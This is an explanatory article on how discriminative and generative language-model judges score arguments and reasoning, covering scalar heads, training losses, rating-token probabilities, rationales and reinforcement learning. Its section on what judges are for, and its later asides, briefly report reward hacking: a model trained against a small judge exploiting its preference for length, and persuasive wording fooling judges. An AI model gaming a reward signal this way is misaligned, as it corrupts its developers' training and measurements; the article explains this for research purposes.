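# Discriminative and Generative Judges of Arguments and Reasoning

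## What it means to judge an argument or a piece of reasoning

An automated judge is a language model that scores or compares texts by the quality of the reasoning in them. Developers use judges to choose among several answers to a question, to provide feedback for training other models, and to measure how well a model reasons. The literature also calls them verifiers, reward models or evaluators. The two main forms are discriminative judges, which output a score without writing anything first, and generative judges, which write an assessment before giving a score or verdict.

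### One argument and two critiques

Many philosophers hold that nobody can derive a claim about what ought to be from claims about what is. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) includes a short argument that seems to do this. The first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and the second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. Both premises look like descriptions, one of a person's opinion and the other of her reliability, and the conclusion follows from them.

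The dataset pairs this position text with several critiques, or arguments against it. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The word is there, but the premise only reports a belief. Aunt Dahlia could hold that belief in a world where Bertie has no obligations, so the premise doesn't assert that anyone ought to do anything. A better critique objects to the second premise. If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then we ought to do whatever she believes we ought to do, which is a moral claim. Three researchers gave the first critique overall scores of 0.00, 0.00 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and gave the second 0.95, 1.00 and 1.00.

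A discriminative judge would return one number per critique, perhaps 0.1 and 0.9 if it judged well. If it judged badly, a reader couldn't tell why from the numbers alone.

A generative judge also returns prose. Cooper and colleagues print the assessment that Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, wrote of the weak critique, following the researchers' scoring guide heading by heading. The model wrote that the first premise is "grammatically descriptive", which should have defeated the critique, but then wrote that the premise "smuggles in normative content" and gave an overall score of 0.9. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without much actual thinking. The written explanation did not make the judgement right, but it lets a reader see where the judgement went wrong, which the score alone would not.

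### Rationales, backbones and forward passes

A generative judge's rationale is the assessment it writes. Many papers also call this text a critique, which makes it easy to confuse with the critiques being judged. A judge's backbone is the language model it is built from. A forward pass is one run of that model over its input, and it produces either a score or a set of probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word).

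A language model runs one forward pass for each token it writes. A discriminative judge needs only one pass per text, so it has to work everything out within that pass. A generative judge that writes a 300-token rationale takes about 300 more passes, but it can write down an intermediate finding and use it in later passes, much as a person uses scratch paper. Reasoning that a model writes out step by step before its answer is called chain of thought. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude that generative judges generally do better, and suggest that chain of thought is probably the reason. They add that generative judges usually cost more to run and are harder to train.

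### Three choices under two labels

Whoever builds a judge makes three separate choices, but the labels "discriminative" and "generative" tend to make them look like a single choice between two options.

One choice is whether the judge writes anything before it decides, and the label "generative" does not reliably indicate that it does. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes three judges of mathematical solutions and calls all of them generative, but only one writes a rationale. Another gives only a "correct" or "incorrect" for each step plus a final verdict. The third answers only "Yes" or "No", so it is discriminative despite its label. Liu and colleagues describe two hybrids. GenRM writes a rationale and then takes its score from the probability of a word such as "Yes". CLoud has one output layer for writing the rationale and a second for producing a number.

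Another choice is whether to train the judge for the task. Claude Opus 4 rated the Aunt Dahlia critique with no special training, using only a prompt that contained the scoring guide. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* trains a smaller model, Qwen 3.6-27B, on the same researchers' ratings to rate a critique from 0 to 9 in a single forward pass. A gap between these two judges could come from the rationale, the training, or the size of the backbone. Much of the published evidence has the same problem, because it comes from comparing a trained judge with an untrained one, or a small model with a large one, and attributing the result to the form of the judge.

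Some studies make cleaner comparisons than most. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trains discriminative and generative judges on shared backbones. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues, 2024) prompts the same models, without further training, both with and without a request to explain their reasoning. However, its prompt asks for the rating before the explanation, so the explanation can't have informed the rating.

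The remaining choice is whether the judge scores one text or compares two. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, had 12 untrained models compare pairs of arguments, answering only "A", "B" or "Tie". (One of their prompts is called "chain-of-thought" and lists sub-questions to consider, but the model still outputs only the label.) The case for comparison is that people can choose the better of two arguments more easily and consistently than they can score either one. The Bradley–Terry model then turns many comparisons into a score for each argument. It gives every argument a strength γ and sets the chance that argument 1 beats argument 2 at γ₁/(γ₁ + γ₂), so an argument of strength 3 should beat one of strength 1 three times in four. A comparison doesn't show whether either argument is good.

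These choices combine freely, as a handful of actual judges show:

| Judge | Writes a rationale first | Trained for the task | Texts per judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 rating critiques (Cooper and colleagues) | yes | no | one |
| Qwen 3.6-27B after training (*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*) | no | yes | one |
| Models answering "A", "B" or "Tie" (Ocampo and colleagues) | no | no | two |
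| Generative judge of whole solutions (Lee and colleagues) | yes | yes | one |

### What the score is a score of

A pupil simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes and gets 1/4. The answer is correct even though the method is invalid. Should a judge of reasoning accept this solution?

Judging a piece of reasoning can mean judging its final answer or its steps. Lee and colleagues distinguish outcome labels from step labels. The outcome label is 1 if the final answer matches the known answer and 0 if it doesn't, regardless of the steps. Step labels record whether each step is correct. The pupil's solution gets a 1 for the outcome and a 0 for the crossing-out. Outcome scoring gives the whole solution one score, while step scoring scores each step and combines the results into one number.

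A simple checker is enough when someone already knows the answer or can run tests on a program's output. Judges are for problems that nobody has solved yet or that have no checker. Mathematics is still a convenient place to test judges, since researchers can try them on solved problems and count their mistakes.

Arguments about disputed questions can't be checked this way. Cooper and colleagues use the term *conceptual* for questions, including most of philosophy, that have no accessible true answer and no accepted method for finding one, but on which people can make progress by arguing. They are betting that people can judge an argument on such a question even when they can't judge the conclusion. Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best total consequences for welfare, and Bob replies that the theory fails when the amounts of welfare are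 infinite. If Alice said at the start that she was only talking about finite cases, Bob's reply is nearly irrelevant. A utilitarian and an anti-utilitarian can agree on that, even though nobody knows whether utilitarianism is true.

Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that this approach has limits. Some critiques simply deny a contentious premise, such as the existence of God, so the rater has to take a side on it. Others appeal to intuition, and raters with different intuitions will score them differently.

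A good argument needs more than true sentences. For example, the dataset contains a critique of approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like. The critique is that voters would still have to think strategically. Four raters scored its correctness between 0.96 and 1.00 but gave it only 0.27 to 0.35 overall, largely because the point it attacks is not very central to the case for approval voting.

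### Logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality

The phrase "good argument" is ambiguous. *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) divides its meaning into three dimensions. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), a review of 103 datasets, finds this scheme the most commonly adopted.

- **Logical quality**, or cogency: the premises are worthy of belief, they bear on the conclusion, and together they give enough reason to accept it.
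- **Rhetorical quality**, or effectiveness: the argument persuades its audience. Credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, a fitting tone and a sensible order all contribute.
- **Dialectical quality**, or reasonableness: the argument helps to resolve the disagreement, in a way the audience can accept, and answers the objections that one could expect.

Mirzakhmedova and colleagues use an example that shows how an argument's logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality can differ. A speaker wants to abolish the death penalty because it legitimises an irreversible act of violence and because fallible courts will always risk executing innocent people. Logically, one can ask whether an unavoidable risk is enough to justify abolition, given that societies accept such risks elsewhere. Rhetorically, the question is whether the speech would move an undecided listener. Dialectically, the argument is weak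 because it doesn't answer an opponent who thinks that executions deter murder.

In the logician's strict sense, an argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion must follow from them. This standard is stricter than cogency, and few everyday arguments meet it, which is why Wachsmuth and colleagues work with cogency. Both properties differ from persuasiveness. In 1969, the philosopher Chaïm Perelman asked whether a strong argument is one that persuades its audience or one that *ought* to.

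Cogency and effectiveness often go together in ordinary texts. Wachsmuth and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between them across 304 short arguments from debate websites. The figure may well be inflated because the same annotators gave both scores, but some link is expected, since good reasons are one way to persuade people. A judge could therefore learn to detect only persuasiveness and still look accurate at judging cogency, as long as the two coincide. Datasets make this more likely because, according to the 2025 review, they give rhetorical effectiveness the most attention. This is probably in part because debate websites supply ready-made votes on who was persuasive.

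Judging persuasiveness and judging logic can produce different rankings. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) ranks 22 debaters, some human and some language models, on both. Model configurations took the top nine places for persuasiveness, based on 9,702 comparisons by crowd workers. An automated assessment of the logic reordered the list substantially, and the humans became much more competitive. Because that assessment was automated, the study shows more firmly that the two rankings differ than which debaters reasoned well. Mathematics gives a cleaner test because persuasive wording doesn't affect whether a solution is correct. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) reports that persuasive language raised the scores all 14 judges in the study gave to incorrect solutions.

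A judge should be open to compelling arguments without being overly impressionable. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) sets this aim for decision-makers in its discussion of models as aids to legal decisions.

### What judges are for, and what their errors cost

The simplest use of a judge is to select an answer. In best-of-N, a model produces N candidate answers to a question and the user keeps the one the judge scores highest. Only the order of the scores matters, so a judge that scores every candidate 0.2 too high still picks the same answer. A wrong pick affects only the answer to that one question. Wrong picks become easier to make as N grows, because each extra candidate could be a wrong answer that the judge overrates.

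Errors do more damage in training. In reinforcement learning, the judge's score serves as a reward, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. If the judge has a weakness, the model under training can learn to exploit it, a problem known as reward hacking. One mistaken preference can then shape thousands of later answers. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) gives an example. When its developers trained a model against a judge with 7 billion parameters, the scores tended to rise because the answers got longer. With a judge of 72 billion parameters the length stayed much more stable. (The comparison is about size, and tells us nothing about discriminative against generative judges.)

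This is also why a good test score doesn't qualify a judge equally for best-of-N selection and training. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for judges, finds that accuracy on the benchmark is a strong predictor of best-of-N performance, but is necessary and not sufficient for training. Scoring individual steps doesn't solve the problem. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that learned judges of single steps can be biased and open to reward hacking, whereas a trustworthy check of the final answer is hard to game but gives little information about which steps helped. Judges can also filter a model's training data, in which case their errors reach the model more slowly.

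The last use of a judge is to measure how well a model argues. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a model writes a new critique of a position and a second model rates it, using the scoring guide and three critiques that experts have already rated. Errors in these ratings mislead people about what a model can do and may affect which models they choose or trust, even though they don't affect the model's answers or training. Random errors largely average out over hundreds of critiques, but a preference for fluent prose would still rank the most fluent models too high.

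## How a discriminative judge turns a text into a score

Developers usually build a discriminative judge by taking a language model and replacing the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number. The rest of the model keeps what it learned in earlier training. They then train the judge on labelled examples to give better texts higher scores.

### From text to hidden state to score

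*RRC* (2026) and *You Only Judge Once* (2026) describe the same standard pipeline. The judge reads the question and answer as one sequence of tokens. The backbone turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. A position's hidden state is its vector after the last layer. Only the final position can draw on the whole text, so the judge normally computes the score from that position's hidden state.

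A model that writes text would now multiply this hidden state by a large matrix to get one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. A judge has a scalar head instead. The head multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results:

r = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d

Here r is the score, h₁ to h_d are the d entries of the hidden state, and w₁ to w_d are weights learned in training. Suppose the hidden state had only three entries, 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5, and the weights were 0.5, 0.3 and 1.0. The score would be 1.0 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.2. Real hidden states have a thousand entries or more, and some heads are slightly more elaborate. For example, *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-layer head on a backbone with 1.5 billion parameters.

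The head only computes a weighted sum of the hidden state, so it can't separate a valid proof from an invalid one unless the backbone has already encoded the difference there. Developers therefore usually train the backbone along with the head.

### Training on labels and training on pairs

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the judge is on an example. Training adjusts the judge's weights to reduce the average loss.

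If each answer comes with a label, correct or incorrect, the usual choice is binary cross-entropy. The score first becomes a probability p through the logistic function σ, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

p = σ(r) = 1 / (1 + e^(−r))

L = −[z log p + (1 − z) log(1 − p)]

L is the loss, z is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and log is the natural logarithm. One of the two terms is always zero, so the loss is −log p for a correct answer and −log(1 − p) for an incorrect one. A score of 1.2 gives a probability p of about 0.77. The loss is then 0.26 if the answer is correct and 1.46 if it is incorrect, so confident mistakes produce a large loss.

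Sometimes the data say only which of two answers is better. The Bradley–Terry model from the previous section covers this case if the judge treats e^r as an answer's strength γ. The chance that the first answer beats the second then depends only on the difference between their scores, and the loss is

L = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

where r_w is the score of the preferred answer (the winner) and r_l is the score of the other (the loser). Suppose the winner scores 1.2 and the loser 0.4. The difference is 0.8, which gives a preference probability of σ(0.8) ≈ 0.69 and a loss of about 0.37. If the data had favoured the other answer, the probability would have been 0.31 and the loss 1.17. The training step pushes the two scores apart with a force equal to 1 minus the preference probability, here 0.31. Once the winner leads by 3 points that force falls to about 0.05, so training spends most of its effort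 on pairs that the judge gets wrong or finds close.

The choice of loss affects what the score means. Binary cross-entropy trains the judge to estimate the probability that an answer is correct, which can be compared across questions. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so 101.2 and 100.4 give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4. The shift can differ from question to question, so, as *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) points out, a score of 0.8 has no stable meaning across prompts. This is harmless in best-of-N, where all the candidates answer the same question, but it matters a lot if someone wants to reject every argument below a set threshold.

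Pairs can come from automatically checked answers instead of people's comparisons. Montgomery and colleagues sampled one solution from each of ten models for each of their mathematics problems, and a program checked the final answers. They paired every correct solution with every incorrect one, so a problem with four correct and six incorrect solutions supplied 24 pairs from ten forward passes. They dropped problems on which all ten models succeeded or all ten failed, because these supplied no pairs. They also penalised large scores, which keeps the scores centred near zero. Although the judge learns from pairs, it scores one solution at a time.

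### Reading the score from rating tokens

A judge can also do without a new head. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* asks the model for a rating from 0 to 9 but doesn't let it write one. The researchers take the logits of the ten digit tokens, turn them into probabilities p₀ to p₉ that add up to 1, and compute the expected value:

E = 0 × p₀ + 1 × p₁ + … + 9 × p₉

With invented probabilities for two critiques, and none on the digits 0 to 3, the calculation looks like this:

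| | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Most likely digit | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critique A | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 8 | 7.70 |
| Critique B | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 | 8 | 6.65 |

If the score were the model's most likely digit, both critiques would get an 8. The expected value also uses the rest of the distribution and ranks A above B. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared the two methods on untrained judges and found the expected value more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. Much of the gain came from ties. When GPT-4o rated answers from 1 to 9 without writing an explanation, its most likely digits tied on 17% of the pairs in a standard benchmark. The expected values picked the better answer in 72% of those ties.

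Single digits are convenient scores because each is one token. A model that writes "3.8" spreads the number over three tokens, and *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) notes that the first token's probability is then a noisy guide to the intended score. Models can also be overconfident. In *Unused information in token probability distribution of generative LLM* (2024), the model put nearly 100% of its probability on one rating, which left almost nothing to average. The paper's remedy was to divide the logits by 10 before the softmax. This reduces a logit lead of 10 to a lead of 1, so the odds of one rating over another fall from about 22,000:1 to 2.7:1.

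*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* trains the judge's probabilities towards a bell curve centred on the expert's rating, so the penalty is much smaller for a near miss than for a distant one. If the judge were trained on the expected value alone, it could hit a target of 4.5 by putting half its probability on 0 and half on 9.

The same method works with a yes-or-no question. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all tokens that mean "yes" and divides the sum by the total for "yes" and "no" tokens. If the "yes" tokens total 0.6 and the "no" tokens total 0.2, the score is 0.75. Recording only the verdict would discard most of the information needed to rank answers.

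These methods still read the final hidden state, but through weights that the model already has for its digits or for "yes" and "no". A new scalar head starts with random weights and is useless before training, whereas rating tokens give a usable score immediately. However, these methods require access to the model's probabilities, which some companies don't offer. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* had to approximate the score for Claude Opus 4.8 by switching off extended thinking and averaging eight sampled ratings.

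Liu and colleagues describe implicit judges, a kind of discriminative judge that scores a text without being prompted for a rating. The score comes from comparing a model before and after training on preferences. It is β log(π_θ/π_ref), where π_θ is the probability that the trained model gives to a piece of text, π_ref is the probability under the original model, and β is a scaling constant. A reasoning step that training made twice as probable scores 0.69β.

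### What one pass gives and what it lacks

One pass is efficient partly because the backbone can process all the tokens of a finished text in parallel, while it has to write a rationale one token at a time. The judge that Montgomery and colleagues trained scored 32 solutions with about 2% of the computation used to generate them. Much of this difference comes from the judge's small size, since the model that wrote the solutions had 32 billion parameters. The pass also involves no random sampling, so the same text always gets the same score, whereas a generative judge may write a different rationale on each run and reach a different verdict.

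Another advantage is that a discriminative judge can learn directly from ratings alone. The experts who rated critiques for Cooper and colleagues mostly gave scores without written reasons. To teach a generative judge by imitation, an expert would have to write a good rationale for each critique, which is far more work than rating it.

Even so, labels are a bottleneck. Cooper and colleagues took about 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short critique, and their dataset has 951 critiques. A judge trained on a narrow set of labels may also do badly on other kinds of text. Liu and colleagues conclude that most judges, especially discriminative ones, generalise poorly to new subjects, difficulty levels and formats. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, suggest this is because retraining the backbone to output scores can distort what it learned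 from predicting text. One remedy they survey, GRM, adds a term to the training objective to preserve the backbone's general-purpose features.

Pan and colleagues also complain that a single score is opaque. Some developers have responded by scoring factual accuracy, style and other qualities separately. These scores can show which quality a text lacks, but not which sentence is faulty or what is wrong with it.

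Finally, the amount of computation doesn't adapt to the difficulty of the text. A longer text takes more computation because it has more tokens, but a subtle fallacy takes no more than an obvious one of the same length. The Poggio Lab at MIT notes that adding layers to a network increases the computation for every input, easy or hard.

### Can a discriminative judge reason?

People often say that these judges can't reason and only recognise patterns. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) give evidence for this in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*. They altered what the judge could see when scoring solutions to mathematics problems, and measured how much the scores changed. Deleting the question made comparatively little difference. In one test, using a 1.5-billion-parameter judge to choose the best of 16 solutions raised average accuracy from 64.4% to 66.5%, or to 66.1% when the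 question was hidden.

A judge can do without the question, probably because a worked solution usually restates much of it. Altering the numbers in the question changed the scores a lot, so the judge did compare the solution with the question when it had both. Xu and colleagues conclude that such judges assess coherence more than correctness. That seems fair for the small judges they tested, but checking coherence also takes some computation, and the result doesn't show that judges with larger backbones are limited in the same way.

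Question-answering results show that a language model can combine facts within one pass. In 2023, the researcher Leo Gao asked whether models would learn to add the atomic number of uranium to Euler's age at death without writing any steps. The model has to recall 92 and 76 and then add them. According to *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered correctly 128 times out of 128.

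This ability is uneven. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* tests questions that require a model to recall an unstated fact and use it to find another. The best models succeeded 80% of the time when the unstated fact was a country, but only 5% of the time when it was a year. Longer chains are also harder to learn. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained small models from scratch on chains of two to four steps. The number of layers the models needed grew in proportion to the number of steps, and the amount of training data they needed grew exponentially with it.

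A step that depends on an earlier result needs a later layer, because each layer in a pass can use only what the layers before it computed. If a model with 40 layers computes an intermediate result in layer 30, it has ten layers left to use it. A generative judge can write that result as a token and feed it back in at the first layer, so that all 40 layers can use it. A discriminative judge can't do this because it scores the text in a single pass.

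Judging does have one advantage over solving, because the text being judged may already contain the intermediate results. A judge of a detailed proof can check each line against the lines before it. This may be why the scores in Xu and colleagues' experiment changed most when they deleted all the steps and left only the final answer. To reject the weak critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument, however, the judge has to supply a distinction missing from the critique, between asserting an "ought" and reporting that someone believes one.

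A more direct test is to train both kinds of judge on the same backbone. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this with a 4-billion-parameter model in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*. On new examples from the training datasets, the discriminative judge ranked answers better, with a rank correlation with the true order of 0.67, against 0.59 for the generative judge (1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation). On RM-Bench, a benchmark neither had trained on, the generative judge led by 81.3% to 75.7% overall and by 90.9% to 71.1% in mathematics. On PPE Correctness, also new to both, the discriminative judge was slightly ahead overall, at 65.8% to 64.0%. The comparison is imperfect because the generative judge saw all the candidate answers together while the discriminative judge saw them one at a time, and each result comes from a single training run. Still,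 one would expect the large gap in mathematics if written intermediate results matter most for long chains of steps.

A judge can be more accurate when it doesn't explain its rating first. When Wang and colleagues asked untrained models to rate answers, leaving out a brief explanation improved accuracy in 30 of 40 comparisons that used expected values. After a model wrote an explanation, its probabilities tended to concentrate more on one rating, and the expected value lost part of its advantage over the most likely digit. These were older models writing short explanations, so the result is weak evidence about judges trained to reason at length.

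### Newer designs

Several designs from 2025 and 2026 are meant to reduce the need for labels. The most developed is POLAR, which Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) present in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses the actions, and here it is a language model that writes answers. POLAR first trains a judge to recognise whether two answers came from the same policy. Each example contains a prompt, two answers from policy A and one from policy B. The Bradley–Terry loss trains the judge to score the A–A pair above the A–B pair. Nobody has to label the examples, because the developers know which model wrote each answer.

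Recognising authorship differs from recognising quality, so a second stage trains the judge on human rankings of three answers. The best answer becomes the reference, and the judge learns to score the second-best answer as closer to the reference than the worst answer is. In use, the judge always needs a prompt, a reference answer and a candidate answer. Its scalar head measures how well the candidate matches the reference.

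Dou and colleagues report that their 7-billion-parameter judge, POLAR, agreed with human preferences on science and technology questions 81.0% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the best existing judge. Training Llama-3.1-8B with POLAR as the judge raised its average score on 20 benchmarks from 47.4% to 56.3%. Training it with a conventional 72-billion-parameter judge raised the score only to 49.6%.

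Their ablations, which remove one ingredient at a time, suggest that pretraining accounts for only part of this. The model InternLM3-8B started at 56.5%. It reached 59.7% when trained against a conventional judge built from the same human rankings, 60.8% when the judge also had a reference answer, and 63.2% when the judge was also pretrained. Without pretraining, the judges were still competitive at predicting human preferences, so pretraining mattered mainly when the scores served as rewards. Because a judge of this kind scores closeness to a reference rather than soundness, it could mark down a good argument on a disputed question for reaching a different conclusion.

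Other methods use no human labels. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* describes earlier work in which a judge was trained on web pages to score the real continuation of a passage above a continuation taken from another passage. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains judges of single steps without step labels or known answers, and finds them competitive with judges trained on expert annotations. *You Only Judge Once* instead changes the input, putting all the candidate answers together so that the judge can give each its own score in one forward pass. A standard judge needs a separate pass for each answer.

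A discriminative judge can't write out its reasoning before it scores. Lee, Bai and colleagues address this with a hybrid, LatentRM. One copy of the backbone writes a rationale about the candidates, and a second copy with a scalar head reads the candidates and the rationale, then scores the candidates. Training rewards each rationale according to the probability the second copy gives the correct ranking, so the first copy learns to write rationales that help the second score correctly. LatentRM reached 82.8% on RM-Bench and 72.1% on PPE Correctness, ahead of both the discriminative and the generative judge on the same backbone. But it takes more computation than a single pass, and it scored below the plain discriminative judge, 55.4% to 64.1%, on the part of PPE Correctness that tests whether answers follow instructions.

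## How a generative judge reasons its way to a verdict

A generative judge keeps its backbone's output layer and uses it to write both the rationale and the verdict. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early example, GenRM, which judges solutions to mathematics problems.

### From text to rationale to score

In one test problem, Tim cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to three streaming services. Netflix costs $10 a month. Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost $10 each, but he gets 20% off for buying them together. The solution under review uses $8 for the pair instead of $16, so its answer for Tim's savings is $42 instead of $34.

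GenRM's input is the problem, the solution and an instruction to verify the solution step by step. The judge writes its rationale by drawing each token at random according to its probabilities. Here the rationale went through the solution line by line, marked the third step incorrect and recalculated the price of the pair as $16. The text ends with the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and the score is the probability of "Yes" as the next token. GenRM's score for this solution was 0.0015, while a discriminative judge gave it 0.999. (Zhang and colleagues chose the example to illustrate their method, so the gap is not typical.)

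Scores vary from one rationale to the next, so GenRM samples M rationales and averages the results:

s = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_M) / M

Here s is the final score and p₁ to p_M are the probabilities of "Yes" after each rationale. If three rationales give 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7, the score is 1.8 / 3 = 0.6. Zhang and colleagues call this majority voting, but a real vote would count two verdicts of "Yes" and one of "No", ignoring that 0.9 is a firmer "Yes" than 0.7. They normally sampled 32 rationales per solution, and the computation this takes leads Montgomery and colleagues to favour discriminative judges under realistic compute budgets.

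Other generative judges compare answers. The judges in *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) read two answers, write a long chain of thought and name the better one. A knockout tournament can pick the best of 32 candidates in 31 comparisons. Comparing every pair takes 496 comparisons but produces a full ranking.

### Prompting alone

The cheapest generative judge is an ordinary language model with a prompt that asks for a rationale and a verdict. Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Think-J*, compared this with several kinds of training on the same two backbones. They measured how often each judge picked the better of two answers in RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. All the trained judges in this table learned from the same set of human preferences:

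| Judge | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no rationale | 68.8% | 77.4% |
| Prompted, with rationale | 58.8% | 77.5% |
| Fine-tuned on correct rationales | 74.8% | 79.8% |
| Reinforcement learning (Think-J) | 84.1% | 85.3% |
| Discriminative, Bradley–Terry loss | 83.9% | 77.3% |

Asking for a rationale made no difference to Qwen's score and lowered Llama's by ten points, with the largest drop on questions about safety. A model that can write fluent reasoning may not be able to use it to judge.

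These are small models from 2024, and newer ones do much better with only a prompt. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the better answer in 91.6% of pairs from RewardBench 2, and in 93.1% when it reasoned at length first. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 93.4% to 92.6% with the extra reasoning. Models this strong have little room to improve on such benchmarks, so their accuracy there can't show much about what the reasoning contributes.

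### Fine-tuning on rationales that reach the known verdict

Most datasets of judgements lack rationales, so developers can have a model write them and keep only those whose verdict matches the known label, a step called consensus filtering. The judge then learns to predict the remaining rationales and verdicts token by token, as a language model learns from any other text.

The filter checks only the verdict, and with two possible verdicts a guess is right half the time. Suppose a model properly checks 40 solutions out of 100 and guesses on the other 60. All 40 sound rationales pass the filter, but so do about 30 lucky guesses, which make up 43% of the training data. Filtering can also change the mix of lengths in that data, which matters in the experiments of Lee and colleagues.

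Zhang and colleagues reduced the guessing by giving Gemini 1.0 Pro, the model that wrote the rationales, a reference solution with the right final answer. The model could compare it with the solution being judged and locate the error. The researchers filtered the resulting rationales by verdict and trained a smaller model, Gemma-2 9B, on them. The trained judge had to learn to find errors without ever being given a reference solution.

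The judge, trained on grade-school math problems, picked the solution it scored highest from N solutions that Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote to each problem. This raised the share of problems solved from 73% to 93.4% on new grade-school problems, and from 28% to 44.6% on much harder competition problems. The judge's advantage over a discriminative judge tended to grow with difficulty. The share solved was 91.1% against 90.6% in elementary mathematics, and 53.5% against 50.0% in abstract algebra.

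Most of this gain came from the rationales. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version that answered "Yes" or "No" without first writing a rationale, and it performed about as well as the discriminative judge or slightly better, so changing the output from a number to a word contributed little. But another model wrote the training rationales with access to a reference solution, so the rationale-writing judge also had richer training data than the other two.

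A more recent method has a model write the rationale after seeing the verdict. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAM-R²*, first trained a "preference-proving" model on 40,500 comparisons for which people had written reasons. Given two answers and the label, this model writes an argument for why the preferred answer is better. It writes several, and a formula picks the one most specific to the case:

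score = −log P(argument | case and label) / log P(argument)

P is the probability that the model assigns to the argument's text, either with the case in its input or without it. Suppose a specific argument has a log probability of −50 with the case and −100 without it. Its score is −0.5. A stock phrase such as "this answer is clearer and more detailed" might have log probabilities of −60 and −70, for a score of −0.86. The method keeps the specific argument because its score is higher.

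Wang, Mu and colleagues used this model to add rationales to a million labelled comparisons, then trained a judge on them. They followed this with three rounds of self-training, each on half a million unlabelled pairs. In each round the judge predicted which answer was better, the preference-proving model wrote a rationale for that prediction, and the judge trained on both. The final judge, GRAM-R², was built on Llama-3.1-8B and scored 85.7% on RM-Bench. A discriminative judge with the same backbone and labels scored 76.0%, and a simpler generative judge scored 79.2%. Because GRAM-R² also trained on the unlabelled pairs, its lead of nearly ten points over the discriminative judge cannot be attributed to writing rationales alone.

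Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, noticed that models given the right answer as a hint sometimes took shortcuts in their rationales, especially on reasoning tasks. A judge that learns by imitating such rationales may be able to justify a verdict it is given but not work one out itself.

### Reinforcement learning on verdicts

Reinforcement learning needs no example rationales. The judge writes its own, and training rewards it according to the verdict. In *Reward Reasoning Model*, the reward is +1 if the judge names the better answer and −1 if it doesn't, so the reward doesn't depend directly on the rationale.

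The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several rationales for the same pair and compares their rewards. Suppose the judge writes eight, and six lead to the right verdict. If a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one earns -1, the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. Each success is then 0.58 standard deviations above the mean, and each failure is 1.73 below it. Training makes the tokens in the six successful outputs more probable and those in the two failures less probable, in proportion to these numbers. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the judge learns nothing from that pair.

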